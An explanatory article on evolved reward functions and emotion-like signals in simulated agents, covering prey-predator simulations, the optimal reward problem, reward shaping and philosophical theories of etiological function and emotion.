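# Evolved reward functions and emotion-like signals in simulated agents

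## Reward, fitness and selection in simulated agents

Most artificial agents that learn by trial and error use reward functions that a programmer has chosen. In a smaller line of research, simulated agents inherit their reward functions from their parents, with random changes, and the functions that help agents survive and reproduce spread through the population over many generations. Similar methods have produced agents with evolved drives, moods and learning signals, which researchers often describe in terms of emotion.

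In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) simulated a walled square in which circular prey search for food while larger circular predators hunt them. Many of the prey inherit a dislike of seeing predators, meaning only that a negative number enters their score whenever a predator is in view. They do not inherit any knowledge of how to escape. A neural network with random initial settings controls each newborn's movements, so the newborn at first moves aimlessly, loses points near predators, and gradually learns to favour the movements after which the losses stop.

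### Learning within one lifetime

The prey learn by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and shifts its behaviour toward actions that bring a higher total. The *state* is the information the agent acts on, which for prey comes from 32 distance sensors covering a 120-degree arc in front, 18 touch sensors around the body, and readings of its angle, speed and remaining energy. An *action* is a pair of forces applied at the animal's rear, and unequal forces make it turn. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It is a small neural network that outputs a range of likely forces, so the same prey in the same state will sometimes act differently.

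The *reward function* is the rule that turns what an agent senses and does into the number its learning tries to increase. For the prey, the reward at each step is

$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,f + 0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}$$

where $n$ is the number of food items the animal has just eaten and $f$ is its motor effort as a share of the maximum. The two $s$ terms give the closeness of the nearest fellow prey and the nearest predator, from 0 (none in range) to 1 (touching). Meals are rare and the other terms are active much of the time, which is why the formula scales those terms down. The four weights, written $w$, are the inherited part.

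Suppose a prey animal has a food weight of 10 and a predator weight of −20. It gains 10 points from a meal and loses one point for each step it spends with a predator at a sensor reading of 0.5, so ten such steps cancel a meal. A sibling with a predator weight of +20 would gain one point per step at the same reading, so it would learn to approach the predator.

Rewards arrive one step at a time, but what an agent does now affects rewards much later. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at a sum of future rewards, usually with a discount on distant ones. Kanagawa and Doya multiply by 0.999 for each step of delay, so a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. The *value function* is a learned prediction of this discounted sum:

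$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $\gamma$ is the discount and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. A state's reward can differ from its value. A patch of food may give a high immediate reward but have a low value because predators patrol it. Bare ground on the way to a safe patch gives no reward, but its value is high because it leads to food. Value also changes with experience, whereas a prey animal's reward function stays the same from birth to death.

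Many learning methods work from the gap between prediction and outcome. If the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, the *prediction error* is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

A positive error means things went better than predicted, and the learning method makes the action that led to it more likely. A negative error makes the action less likely.

No individual can learn from its own death, which is why Kanagawa and Doya expect an inborn fear of predators. A prey animal rewarded only for food would never receive a penalty for being caught, because its reward signal would stop when it died. A penalty for merely seeing a predator arrives while the animal can still learn from it.

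### Selection across lifetimes

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that copies agents or designs with random changes and lets some leave more copies than others. The *genotype* is the data that passes from parent to copy. In the prey, it consists only of the four reward weights, because the learned network is lost when the prey dies. If prey late in a run avoid predators better than their ancestors did, the improvement must come from changes in those weights or in their environment, including the predators, which also evolve.

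*Mutation* adds random noise to the weights that each prey animal inherits from its single parent. Kanagawa and Doya drew the noise from a heavy-tailed distribution. About half of the changes are smaller than 0.33, but roughly one in a hundred is larger than 4, so a single birth can produce a quite different reward function. The founders' weights were all close to zero, so the first prey were nearly indifferent to predators. The experimenters chose to include a weight for seeing predators, but selection determined its sign and size.

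*Selection* is whatever makes some genotypes leave more copies than others, and programs implement it in two ways.

In *scored selection*, the experimenter writes a fitness score, and a program ranks agents by it and copies the best. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define a fitness function generally as one that takes the whole history of an agent's life and returns one number, such as the amount of food it ate. They do not specify how to search for high scores, and in one of their experiments the program tried 54,000 reward functions from a prepared list. Such a search scores reward functions but has no parents or offspring, so it is evolutionary only in a loose sense.

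In *unscored selection*, agents live, die and reproduce by the rules of the simulated world, and no part of the program compares them. The prey evolve this way. Each food item adds one unit of energy, while moving and staying alive use energy. A prey animal's chance of producing a child rises steeply once it holds between 20 and 30 units. It dies if a predator eats it or its energy falls below zero. It also risks dying at every step, and this risk increases with age and with low energy.

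Under scored selection, *fitness* is a number that the program computes and uses to select agents, whereas under unscored selection it describes how well an agent survived and reproduced, which an observer can work out afterwards by counting descendants. What makes an agent successful can change during an unscored run, because it depends on how many predators there are and what the other prey are doing.

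Experimenters still influence unscored selection. Kanagawa and Doya set the energy consumption rates, capped the population at 450 prey and 50 predators, and tuned the birth and death rules so that both species would usually last long enough to evolve. But they did not specify that avoiding predators was good, and no score in their program rewards it.

Learning and selection are nested processes. The *inner loop* is learning within one lifetime, which adjusts the prey's network. The *outer loop* is selection, a slower process that changes the reward weights prey start life with. Runs of 10.24 million steps contained between 473 and 501 generations of prey, or about 21,000 steps per generation. The network updates after every 1,024 steps of experience, so there is time for about twenty updates per generation.

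The two loops suit different kinds of information. According to Singh and colleagues, the reward function comes to reflect what holds across lifetimes, while learned values reflect what is particular to one lifetime. For example, predators are a danger to every prey animal in the simulation, but each animal has to find out for itself where food is on a given morning.

### Why an animal's reward comes from inside it

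Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning show an agent receiving rewards from its environment, along with everything else it senses. This works well for a chess program that receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but Singh and colleagues argue that it is seriously misleading for animals. Food and mates are in the outside world, but the signals that make an animal repeat an action come from its own nervous system.

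Their remedy is to divide the environment in two. The external environment is the world as usually understood. The internal environment includes the muscles, the organs and the brain systems that produce reward signals. The "agent" in the strict sense is only the part that learns and decides. It treats reward as given, although the reward comes from the same body. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, make a similar point about the critic, the component that issues rewards. In an animal the critic is inside the organism, so it can respond to internal conditions such as blood sugar, and the same food can be worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one.

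The simulated prey fit this description fairly well. Each animal inherits its reward formula, so two siblings facing the same predator can receive opposite rewards. The learning method cannot change the formula's weights.

If rewards come from inside the agent, we need to explain why they take the form they do. As Belikov (2026) remarks in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, nobody gives an organism a reward function, so evolution must have produced preferences of some kind. Experiments with evolved rewards reproduce that process on a small scale, where an observer can record every birth and every weight.

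### Events, reward signals, values and emotional states

People use the word "reward" loosely, which causes confusion in discussions of emotion. A predator coming into range is an *event* in the world. The −1 that a particular prey animal's formula returns is a *reward signal*. The animal's prediction that being in this corner of the square tends to lead to bad outcomes is a learned *value*, which it can have even when no predator is in sight. None of these is an *emotional state*, which lasts for some time and changes how the animal responds to many things at once.

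Research on dopamine gives good reason to keep the terms apart. In mammals, short bursts of firing in dopamine neurons follow the prediction error more closely than the reward, although dopamine is popularly known as the brain's reward chemical. Once an animal has learned that a light comes before a sip of juice, the burst occurs at the light, and the fully expected juice produces little or none. If the juice fails to arrive, firing drops below its resting rate. The dopamine signal may also have a limited connection with how an animal's life is going overall. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) notes that satisfaction and happiness in real life often involve less clear-cut events, which may engage other brain systems.

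Emotional states have no agreed definition, but there are workable lists of their features. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* (2022) includes one proposed by the neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs. On their list, emotions are positive or negative, vary in intensity and tend to outlast their triggers, and the same emotion can arise in different contexts. In *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, Adolphs (2026) treats emotions as evolved states that control behaviour at a level between reflexes, which are too rigid, and deliberate action, which is too slow. The escape response of a crayfish does not qualify in his view, because a small set of neurons triggers it in an all-or-nothing way and it ends at once.

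Adolphs also does not count hunger and thirst as emotions, because they are not about anything in the surroundings, or moods, because they do not come in episodes. He doubts that the brain's reward system should count as an emotion, because it serves nearly every sort of learning and motivation and produces far more varied behaviour than the stereotyped behaviour typical of emotions.

Other researchers use a broader category. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* (2025) groups brief emotions and long moods together as affective states. The term *affective control state* is useful for a lasting internal state, such as hunger or mood, that changes how an agent responds to what it senses, whether or not that state is called an emotion.

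The prey's fear-like reward seems to match the feature list only weakly. It is negative and varies in strength, but the predator term in the formula falls to zero as soon as the predator leaves sensor range, and the network has no memory that could carry an alarm from one step to the next. Learning leaves a lasting trace in the network, but this is closer to a habit or a skill than to a state of fear. The animal's energy level also persists and affects its decisions, but it resembles hunger.

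Moerland and colleagues describe a broader theory by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, in which emotions result from primary reinforcers such as taste, friendly touch and pain, all of which specify goals for survival and reproduction. Under this theory, an inherited penalty for seeing predators is at least the right sort of starting point. In many computer models, researchers go further and apply emotion words directly to quantities such as value. Whether a simulated agent "has fear" can therefore depend on which of the four things a researcher had in mind, before any question about evolution comes up.

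None of these definitions settles whether an animal or a program feels anything. Adolphs treats emotions as functional states that may or may not come with conscious experience, and the following sections are also about emotions in this functional sense.

Some philosophers hold that a state is an emotion only if it has a function it acquired through a history of selection. On this view, fear exists today because of what it did for the ancestors of those who have it. A system that has only been trained, by gradient descent or some other learning method, has no reproducing population in its past, so it appears to lack what this view requires. The simulated prey do have ancestors, and they inherited their reward weights through hundreds of generations in which some prey left descendants and others did not. This raises the question of whether signals shaped by selection inside a simulation meet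 these philosophers' condition.

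## What it takes for an emotion to have a function from its history

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Many philosophers of biology explain the difference by the heart's history. Hearts exist today because pumping blood helped earlier animals reproduce, whereas the noise made no difference. A trait's *etiological function*, or selected-effect function, is an effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait exists. The *history requirement* is the claim that a state is an emotion only if it has an etiological function. How demanding this requirement is depends on what counts as selection, which is disputed.

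### The definition and its conditions

The philosopher Justin Garson reads "Zebras have stripes to deter biting flies" as a claim about earlier zebras. Their stripes deterred flies, which helped them leave more offspring than stripeless zebras, and that is part of why zebras have stripes now. This reading avoids the problem of an effect producing its own cause, since stripes can deter flies only once they exist.

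Larry Wright gave an influential early version of the theory in 1973. On his account, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. This formula does not include selection, and Christopher Boorse found a counterexample. A scientist notices a leak in a gas hose but passes out from the fumes before mending it. The leak is still there because it knocked the scientist out, but knocking people out is not its function.

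Later definitions exclude the leak by requiring a history of copying. For Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, a thing has F as a "proper function" if it is a reproduction of earlier things that did F, partly thanks to the properties it copies from them, and if it exists because they did F. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, put natural selection into the definition itself: a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. The common core is:

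> Trait T has function F if T is present today because earlier instances of T did F and were selected for doing F.

In *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, Rama (2025) quotes four conditions from the philosopher Marc Artiga. We can illustrate them with the simulated prey, leaving aside for now whether selection inside a computer counts as real selection.

1. Variation: some individuals had a trait that did F and others did not. Mutation gave some prey a negative weight for seeing predators and gave others a positive one.
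2. Inheritance: offspring tended to resemble their parents. Each prey animal starts with its parent's weights, slightly changed.
3. Differential reproduction: individuals whose trait did F reproduced more successfully than the rest.
4. Causation: F itself contributed to that success. Suppose the penalty for seeing predators spread because it taught prey to keep away from them. Then teaching avoidance is its function. If it spread because it made prey sit still and save energy, its function is to save energy.

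When all four hold, F helps explain why T is now present in a population. Selection explains why stripes are common among zebras, but Garson doubts that it can explain why a particular zebra has them, since that depends on the genes the zebra inherited and how it developed.

Buller (1998) adds in *Etiological Theories of Function* that the variants must have faced the same environment. If one person lifts a chair and another fails to lift an identical chair because it is bolted to the floor, we learn nothing about who is stronger. Likewise, prey that happen to be born far from any predator may leave more young whatever their weights.

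Buller also distinguishes a strong theory, which requires all of this, from a weak one, which requires only that a trait be hereditary and have contributed to ancestors' fitness. Some useful traits may never have had an alternative. If no mutation ever produced an alternative to some step in making sperm, there was no selection for that step, so it has no function under the strong theory. Buller prefers the weak theory, under which the step does have a function.

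Because functions depend on the past, a trait can have a function that it cannot perform. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it faulty. The same would be true of a fear response that no longer reacts to danger. A new mutation, however useful, has no function. The first prey animal born with a strong dislike of predators would have a helpful reward weight with no etiological function, though the same weight could have one in its distant descendants. Millikan even accepts that an exact double of a person, formed by accident, would have a heart without a function.

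### Selection for a trait and selection of a trait

Traits often occur together, so the success of animals with a trait is not enough to give that trait a function. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) distinguishes selection *for* a trait, which means that having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, from selection *of* a trait, which means only that organisms with it have higher average fitness. He illustrates this with a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. If all the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other colour, only red marbles get through. There is selection *of* red marbles but selection *for* roundness, because a green round marble would have got through too.

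Buller applies the distinction to polar bears. A warm coat is also a heavy coat, so bears with warm coats and bears with heavy coats have the same average fitness. But only the warmth helped them survive, so keeping the bear warm is a function of the coat and weighing the bear down is not.

This matters for simulated agents because the prey inherit all four of their reward weights together from a single parent. A prey animal with an excellent food weight may leave many descendants, who also inherit whatever weight it had for seeing other prey. That second weight could become common over the generations without ever helping the prey, so its spread doesn't show that it has a function. To show that, an experimenter needs evidence that the weight made a difference, for example from changing it while leaving the others alone.

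Emotions raise the same problem. Garson suggests that male jealousy may have the function of making males wary of being cuckolded. It might instead be a by-product of something else that selection favoured. On an etiological theory, which of these is true depends on what happened in the past, not on what anyone now thinks of jealousy.

### Functions without reproduction

Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, argues that a trait can gain a function through selection without being copied. He defines a trait's function as whatever it did that made it reproduce more than its rivals in a population, or last longer than they did (*differential retention*). Neurons do not have offspring, but some outlast their neighbours because of how they are connected. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and keep the piercing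 cry for that reason. Garson thinks both processes create new functions within a single lifetime.

His main argument is that differential retention has the same two attractions as the traditional theory. Both show how an effect can explain a trait's presence and how a trait can malfunction, so the insistence on copying looks arbitrary.

Critics object that Garson's theory gives functions to rocks. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain because they are hard, so the theory implies that hardness has a function, but a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Garson first answered that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting, and rocks scattered on a beach erode separately. Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile grind each other down. Garson then required each member to interact with many others, and critics responded with the example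 of rocks in a tumbler, which do. Garson's revised 2024 definition requires members to affect one another's chances by using common resources, as animals do at a waterhole.

A series of amendments like this is a reason to doubt a theory, but the traditional theory has similar problems. Kenneth Schaffner described a machine that happens to duplicate ball bearings when they fall into gaps, and smooth ones fall in more often. Smooth bearings become common through differential reproduction, but few people would say that their smoothness has a function.

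Fred Dretske gave another account of learned functions in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, which Ludwig (1993) sets out in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*. An internal state *indicates* a condition if, given fixed background conditions, the state occurs only when the condition holds. The state acquires the *function* of indicating the condition when learning recruits it to cause some behaviour because of what it indicates. After that, the state can occur when the condition doesn't hold, and so represent something falsely.

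In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, likes them, and forms a connection between that state and pecking. The connection forms partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present, so the state now has the function of indicating them. It can gain this function even if the bird's ancestors never saw a red pellet.

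For action and belief, Dretske required learning and did not accept evolution as a substitute. He discussed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside the plant must track the season, but nobody thinks it acts on a belief about the date. The avoidance that each prey animal learns would come closer to meeting this standard than the reward weight that it inherits.

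Ludwig objects that beliefs have no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may do nothing, insult you back or hit you, depending on what else they believe and want, so it is hard to see how reinforcement could recruit the belief for one particular response. The objection also applies to any emotion with flexible effects, since a frightened animal may freeze, hide or run. It is weaker against a simple alarm signal that always has much the same effect.

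### The histories that theories of emotion require

Researchers mean quite different things when they connect emotion with evolution. For Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the founders of a leading school of evolutionary psychology, an emotion is a program that coordinates other programs. The mind has many specialised mechanisms, and some conflict, such as those for sleeping and fleeing. *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions* (2000) describes a person walking alone at night who hears what may be a stalker. Hearing sharpens, hunger and minor pains fade, attention goes to hiding places and to the safety of relatives, and the body prepares to run. Fear is the program that makes all these changes at once. It evolved because being stalked was a recurring situation in which ancestors with well-coordinated responses did better. The history in this account is natural selection over many generations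 in particular ancestral conditions.

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse also requires selection. In *Evolutionary Explanations of Emotions* (1990), he treats emotions as special modes of operation that natural selection has shaped to adjust body, thought and behaviour to the threats and opportunities of particular kinds of situation. He warns against looking for a single function for each emotion. Anxiety, for example, can help an animal escape, avoid a place in future and warn others, and other emotions may contribute to the same ends. The etiological definition allows an emotion to have several functions, because a trait can be selected for more than one effect.

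Paul Griffiths's *What Emotions Really Are* (1997) mainly concerns *affect programs*, the quick, automatic and coordinated responses involved in surprise, fear, anger, disgust, sadness and joy, each with its own pattern of facial expression and bodily change. Griffiths groups these responses primarily by shared ancestry, as anatomists group limbs. A human arm and a whale's flipper are the same structure because both descend from the forelimb of a common ancestor, although one grasps and the other steers. Insect wings and bird wings do similar work but evolved separately. On this approach, human fear and chimpanzee fear belong together because both come from an ancestral response, and a state that evolved separately to do the same work would be at best an analogue. Griffiths also defends selected-effect functions, but descent and function are separate tests, because a trait can keep its ancestry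 after losing its function.

Jesse Prinz holds that an emotion can get its function from learning as well as from evolution. In *Gut Reactions* (2004), he argues that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes, and that these perceptions represent how the world bears on one's well-being. When danger appears, the heart races and the muscles tense, and fear is the perception of that pattern. Fear represents danger, and not merely a racing heart, because its function is to detect danger. Prinz takes this idea from Dretske, who holds that a state represents whatever it has the function of detecting. Learning gives existing bodily responses new triggers and sometimes turns them into new emotions.

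History is least prominent in Edmund Rolls's theory, which defines emotions as states elicited by rewards and punishers. A reward is anything an animal will work to get, and a punisher is anything it will work to avoid or escape. Genes specify some of these directly, and others are learned through association. Rolls argues that it is efficient for genes to specify goals and leave the actions to learning, because no genome could list the right movement for every circumstance. Kanagawa and Doya's prey also inherit their goals and learn their actions. But Rolls's definition refers to what a state does now. Selection explains why animals find these particular things rewarding, but a creature that got its rewards some other way could still have emotions under this definition.

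### The argument against emotions in trained systems

The history requirement supports an argument that *trained-only systems*, which learn but have no reproducing ancestors, have no emotions:

1. A state is an emotion only if it has an etiological function.
2. A state has an etiological function only if a process of selection gave it one.
3. No process of selection gave functions to the states of trained-only systems.
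4. Therefore, trained-only systems have no emotions.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

Premise 1 makes a stronger claim than it may appear to. Evidence that selection shaped fear in animals shows that animal fear has an etiological function, but not that all fear must have one. A defender could close the gap with Millikan's idea of a theoretical definition, the kind a chemist gives in saying that water is H2O. A liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition is not water, and for Millikan something that looks like a heart but lacks the right history is not a heart, just as fool's gold is not gold. If emotions are like this, fear is the selected state behind fearful behaviour, and the behaviour is only a sign of it. But Rolls's definition does not support that step, and Griffiths would replace the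 premise with one about descent. Such a premise would rule out trained-only systems more directly, but it would also rule out any evolved program that is unrelated to animals.

Premises 2 and 3 must use "selection" in the same sense. If it means differential reproduction, premise 3 is true by the definition of a trained-only system, but Garson and Dretske reject premise 2 because they think learning can create functions. Millikan also extends proper functions to learned behaviours and artifacts. On her theory, a product can have a *derived* function if its maker has a function that it normally fulfils by making such products. Brandon Conley uses this idea to argue that synapses, which do not reproduce, derive functions from the evolved brain mechanisms that produce and prune them. One could argue similarly that a network's states derive functions from the purposes of the engineers who trained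 it.

If selection includes differential retention, premise 2 is easier to accept, but premise 3 then needs an argument that training is not selection. Reinforcement learning closely resembles the case of the infant's cry, because the agent tries various actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that were rewarded. The probabilities of the available actions must add up to one, so an action can become more probable only if others become less so, which resembles competition for a shared resource. Training on labelled examples is a harder case. The usual method, gradient descent, slightly adjusts many of a network's connections at each step to reduce its errors, and need not discard any rival. Butlin nevertheless argues that AlexNet, an image classifier trained this way, meets Dretske's conditions, since a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas comes to cause the answer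 "panda" because of that correlation.

Butlin takes this as a sign that Dretske's theory of agency is too permissive, since AlexNet does not pursue any goal. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because an artificial thing cannot be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because *Explaining Behavior* had already discussed learning in artificial neural networks.

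## Why the best reward function differs from fitness

Selection may favour a reward signal that differs from fitness. A reward that copied fitness would give an agent a point each time it did something that counted towards survival or reproduction, and nothing otherwise. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found that other rewards can work much better.

One simulated agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry, and drinking itself adds nothing. But the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Of the 3,240 reward functions compared, all those that beat the best one that simply copied fitness penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, an extra 0.04 points per step. Some other reward functions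 kept the agent from being thirsty far more of the time, but it then ate too rarely.

### The optimal reward problem

The general problem is to find the reward function that produces the fittest agent once the agent has learned from it. Singh and colleagues wrote it in 2010 as

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(\mathcal{E})}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E \rangle}\left[F(h)\right]$$

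The symbols mean the following:

- $A$ is the agent, including its senses and its learning method.
- $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of candidate reward functions for that agent, and $r_A$ is one of them.
- $E$ is a world drawn at random from a set of possible worlds $\mathcal{E}$, with probabilities given by $P$.
- $\langle A(r_A), E \rangle$ is the agent living in that world and learning from that reward function, and $h$ is the complete history of one such life.
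- $F(h)$ is the fitness of that life, a single number.
- The two $\mathbb{E}$ symbols take averages, over worlds and over the different lives that chance could produce in each world.
- $\arg\max$ picks the reward function with the highest average, which is the optimal reward function $r_A^*$.

The agent learns only from its reward $r_A$ and does not have to know the fitness function $F$. The candidate rewards must include a fitness-based reward, whose total over a lifetime equals the agent's fitness. The optimal reward therefore cannot do worse than the fitness-based one, and the experiments show when it does better. Which reward is best depends on the agent as well as the world. Two agents with the same fitness function may need different rewards if one learns faster or remembers more.

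Researchers still use this formulation. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) poses the same optimisation problem for reward functions designed with the help of language models.

### A reward for opening boxes

In one of the 2010 experiments, the agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Two boxes sit in randomly chosen corners for the agent's whole life. A closed box holds food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, during which the agent can eat, and then the food escapes. An open box has a 10 percent chance of closing at each step, which refills it. Fitness is the number of meals the agent eats.

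The agent keeps a table of the estimated long-term value of every action in every state and updates it by prediction error. Its reward depends only on whether it is hungry and how far open each box is, which gives seven possible situations. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 ways of assigning reward values to these situations. They tested each one with a range of learning rates and amounts of random exploration and kept the best result, so that no reward function would score badly just because the learning was poorly tuned.

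They ran the search in two versions of the world. In one, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first half. The best reward functions were:

| Situation | Food throughout | No food in first half |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
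| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

When food is available throughout, the best reward function gives a hungry agent points for a half-open box, before it has eaten anything. When there is no food in the first half, the agent loses 0.01 points for a half-open box but 0.05 in every other hungry situation, so it still learns to open boxes. It spends 10,000 steps without food learning where the boxes are and how to open them, and it eats at a nearly constant rate as soon as food arrives. An agent whose reward is a copy of fitness has to discover at that point that boxes lead to food, and its rate of eating climbs slowly.

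The best reward also makes the agent run back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, which is longer than the average trip to the other box, so an agent that shuttles gets more meals than one that waits. The agent with the fitness-based reward mostly loiters near one box. But a reward can favour opening boxes too strongly. With some candidate rewards, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time than with the best reward, but did not take the time to eat.

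### Why an agent rewarded only for eating gets stuck

In the other 2010 experiment, the agent looks for worms in three dead-end corridors on a 3-by-3 grid. One worm at a time sits at the end of a corridor, and the agent can see it only when standing on it. Once the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

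This agent plans ahead. It counts what has followed each action in each state, treats the frequencies as probabilities, and works out at every step which behaviour would earn the most reward if those probabilities were right. Its reward has two parts:

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action in the same state after one step earns no novelty bonus, repeating it after two steps earns half the bonus, and repeating it after ten steps earns 90 percent. The search set the two weights, $\beta_F$ and $\beta_c$.

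| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Mean worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random action) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With eating as its only reward, the agent did far worse than one that moved at random. Until it eats its first worm, it has no record of food anywhere, so it values all its options equally and wanders at random. After that, it has a record of finding food at one particular corridor end. The next worm always appears somewhere else and stays there until eaten, but the agent goes back to the first spot because its model does not include the fact that it has just emptied it. Each fruitless visit lowers the estimated chance of food there without bringing it to zero, and the agent has never found food anywhere else. It ate barely more than one worm per life on average, which is about what we would expect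 from this behavior.

The best reward includes a novelty bonus so large that the agent keeps moving on to whatever it has not tried lately. It therefore searches the corridors systematically, even though its model still predicts food in the wrong places, and finds a worm about every 24 steps. The small reward for eating is still necessary, because without it the agent would leave most of the worms it found uneaten.

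### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

In both worlds the fitness-based reward describes the goal correctly, and the agent fails because it has too little time or a poor model. According to Singh and colleagues, an agent would not need the extra rewards in the long run if it lived long enough in an unchanging world and its learning method were sure to find the best policy. Even then, its lifetime fitness would depend on how quickly it learned. An agent that remembered which corridors it had checked could also plan a good search with eating as its only reward. Jonathan Sorg, one of the group, referred to such limits in the subtitle of his 2011 doctoral thesis, *Designing Effective Reward for Bounded Agents*.

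Programmers had already been adding extra rewards to speed up learning, but the best-known method cannot make up for these limits. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described *shaping rewards* that leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

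An agent that approaches a promising place gains potential and loses it again on leaving. Over a long life that starts in state $s_0$, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The added terms sum to the same total whatever the agent does, so they don't change the ranking of policies. This is useful when the original reward already leads to good behaviour and the agent only needs help finding it. In the worm world, however, going back to the empty corridor is the best policy according to the agent's faulty model. The added terms don't change the ranking inside that model either, so the agent would still go back.

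Shaping is difficult to use in the boxes world because its effect wears off. Wiewiora showed that shaping rewards have the same effect as starting the agent with different value estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. A shaping reward for handling boxes would help only if its effect outlasted 10,000 steps without food.

Animals also seem to have lasting rewards for exploration. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much of an association between exploring and food or safety, and exploration stays rewarding even when nothing else follows from it. Both findings count against an earlier theory in psychology that curiosity is such a learned association. Singh and colleagues conclude that rewards for exploring and rewards for eating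 differ only in how directly they lead to reproductive success. Even sex only predicts that success, though much more closely than childhood play does.

### Evolved utility in economics

Economists had reached a similar conclusion about people. They call what a person tries to maximise *utility*. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) asked why people get utility from anything other than successful descendants.

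In their model, an agent must decide whether to accept an option, such as eating some food that is risky to get. If it eats, it succeeds in surviving to reproduce with probability $p$, and if it declines, with probability $q$. It receives only noisy signals of the two probabilities, and it must interpret both by the same rule. Let $\Delta = p - q$ be the true advantage of eating and $\delta$ the agent's estimate of it. Success is worth 1 unit of utility, and the act of eating is worth $y$ units in itself. The agent eats when $y + \delta > 0$. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of $y$ that maximises fitness satisfies

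$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \mid \delta = -y\right] = 0$$

The agent should be undecided exactly when eating and declining are equally good on average. If its estimates are accurate in these borderline cases, the best $y$ is zero and it needs no liking for food, because it will eat for the sake of its descendants. If it underrates eating in those cases, a liking for food corrects the error.

Suppose an agent always has a one in three chance of success if it declines to eat, but its estimate of that chance is pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. It knows exactly its chance of success from eating, which also varies evenly between 0 and 1. When the two options look equally good, the chance of success from eating is one half on average, so eating is better by one sixth. The best bonus for eating in this case is one third.

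Utility in this model therefore measures the agent's mistakes about an act, not the act's value. An agent that likes sex and knows how to get it needs no separate liking for courtship, even though courtship may be vital for reproduction. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection would correct such mistakes through tastes because tastes are easier to change than knowledge. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others, selection can favour those whose liking best serves their fitness. Building knowledge of vitamin A into a brain would take far more trial and error. They also suggest that evolution has probably made people especially afraid of dangers they cannot safely learn about from experience, which fits the simulated prey.

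The same reasoning offers an explanation of temptation. A hunter may have good information about whether a hunting trip is too dangerous but poor information about whether a famine is coming. A strong liking for steak would make the hunter take foolish risks, while a weak one would make the hunter too willing to leave a steak uneaten. It would be better to have a moderate liking for steak and feel discomfort at the sight of a steak one is not eating, because the discomfort encourages eating without affecting the decision to hunt. People who put the cashews away before dinner are managing a similar discomfort. This mathematical argument concerns what selection would favour under certain assumptions and does not show how any human taste evolved.

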